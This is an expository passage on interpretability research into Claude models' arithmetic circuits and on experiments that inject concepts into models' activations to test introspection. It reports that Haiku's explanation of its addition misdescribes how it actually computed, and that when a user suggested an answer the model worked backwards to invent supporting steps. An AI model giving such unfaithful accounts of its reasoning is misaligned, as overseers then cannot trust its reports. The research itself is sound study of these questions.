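Haiku also uses this circuit when nobody has asked for a sum. The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 was active when the model had to supply the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal Polymer. Volume 1 came out in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, Haiku gave 1998. They also found the feature active in tables of costs and astronomical measurements.

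Anthropic suggests that the model's explanation of how it adds doesn't match its actual method because it learned to explain and to add in different ways. It learned to explain sums by imitating explanations that people had written, which describe carrying. It had to learn to add internally without examples to imitate, so training produced whatever method worked.

*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) objects to drawing conclusions from this kind of mismatch between a model's explanation and its internal computation. People also explain their answers by giving reasons, not by describing their neurons, which they can't observe, so we shouldn't expect a model to list its activations when we ask it why. That is fair, but Haiku's description is wrong even as an account of its steps, because it includes carrying a 1, which Haiku didn't do. A pupil who reports carrying a 1 has normally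 done so.

What Haiku's explanation tells us about its understanding depends on why we asked for it. A teacher who asks a pupil to explain a sum usually wants to know whether the pupil can show why the answer is right. Haiku did that by correctly describing carrying, which is a valid method. Its answer is therefore evidence that it can explain addition, but only weak evidence, because the same explanation is in many textbooks. It is no evidence of how Haiku added. The mismatch between Haiku's explanation and how it added doesn't show that it fails to understand addition, since people can also do something well and describe wrongly how they do it.

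Haiku's descriptions are sometimes accurate. When it wrote out its steps for a problem that required the square root of 0.64, researchers found features for the square root of 64, as the steps implied. When it needed the cosine of a large number, its answer described a calculation that they found no trace of. Their methods miss a lot, so that alone would be weak evidence that the calculation never happened. But when the user suggested an answer, they could see the model working backwards from it to find steps that would lead there.

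*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that a model computes its explanation separately, after giving its answer, and nothing guarantees that this computation uses whatever produced the answer. Reading more explanations cannot settle whether it does, because an explanation that omits an influence on the answer may still have depended on it. To find out, researchers have to change the model's activations and see whether its explanation changes too.

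### Asking a model about a thought that someone put there

Anthropic published experiments of this kind in October 2025. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded a model's activations when he asked it about a word such as "bread", and subtracted its average activations for other words. The difference is a vector that represents bread. He told the model that someone might inject a thought into its activations, added the vector to some of those activations, and asked whether the model noticed anything and what the thought was about.

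A trial counted as a success only if the model said that it noticed an injected thought, named it correctly, and did both before using the word. Otherwise, the model could have inferred the thought from its own writing about bread, for example, as an onlooker could. With the injection at the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to notice one.

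A positive report is therefore decent evidence of an injection. If the true rate of false alarms were 3%, there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing none in 100 trials, so the true rate is probably no higher than 3%. A positive report from Opus 4.1 is then at least 0.20/0.03, or nearly seven, times as likely with an injection as without one. If it reports nothing, we learn very little, because it failed in about four out of five trials with an injection. Lindsey also warns that models add details he can't check, such as saying that the thought feels like an intrusion, and that they may make these details up.

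In another of his experiments, which is a little like choice blindness, Lindsey made it look as if Opus 4.1 had answered a question with the irrelevant word "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to. The model usually said it was an accident. When he also added the vector for bread to the activations before that point, the model was more likely to accept the word as its own and give a reason for it. The text was the same in both cases, so the model must have drawn on some trace of its earlier activations to judge whether it had meant the word.

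Research in 2026 has mostly studied what the model notices. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced part of the mechanism in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. By default, certain features make the model answer that it notices nothing. Other features respond to many kinds of disturbance in the activations and suppress that default, much as a familiar name suppresses Haiku's default refusal to answer. Before its later training, the model reported an injected thought about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. When the researchers removed the trained model's general tendency to refuse requests, it detected 64% of injections instead of 11%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7%. A model's denial that it notices anything may therefore partly reflect how its developers trained it to talk about itself.

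Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that large open models could often detect a disturbance but not identify it, and tended to guess common words such as "apple". People can similarly feel uneasy and give the wrong reason for it.

The models may be detecting only that they are in an unusual state, since in Lindsey's trials they were in one whenever someone had altered their activations. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, separated the two by using only the wording of the prompt to push models towards a concept. Four open models often reported that someone had tampered with their activations, even when told to distinguish tampering from the effects of the prompt. Singh and colleagues couldn't test the Claude models that Lindsey had used, which may do better.

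Information about a change to a model's activations can also be very easy to find. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave the open model OLMo 3 32B nine sentences, altered its activations for one of them and asked which it was. Guessing would be right 11% of the time. The fully trained base model was right 90% of the time, but a simple probe could find the altered sentence 99% of the time, and the model was right 37% of the time even with random weights, before any training. The effect of an alteration evidently spreads through the network without training, so the 90% need not reflect much self-knowledge. A model that has learned to detect this effect can identify the sentence but may still be unable to say how it added 36 and 59.
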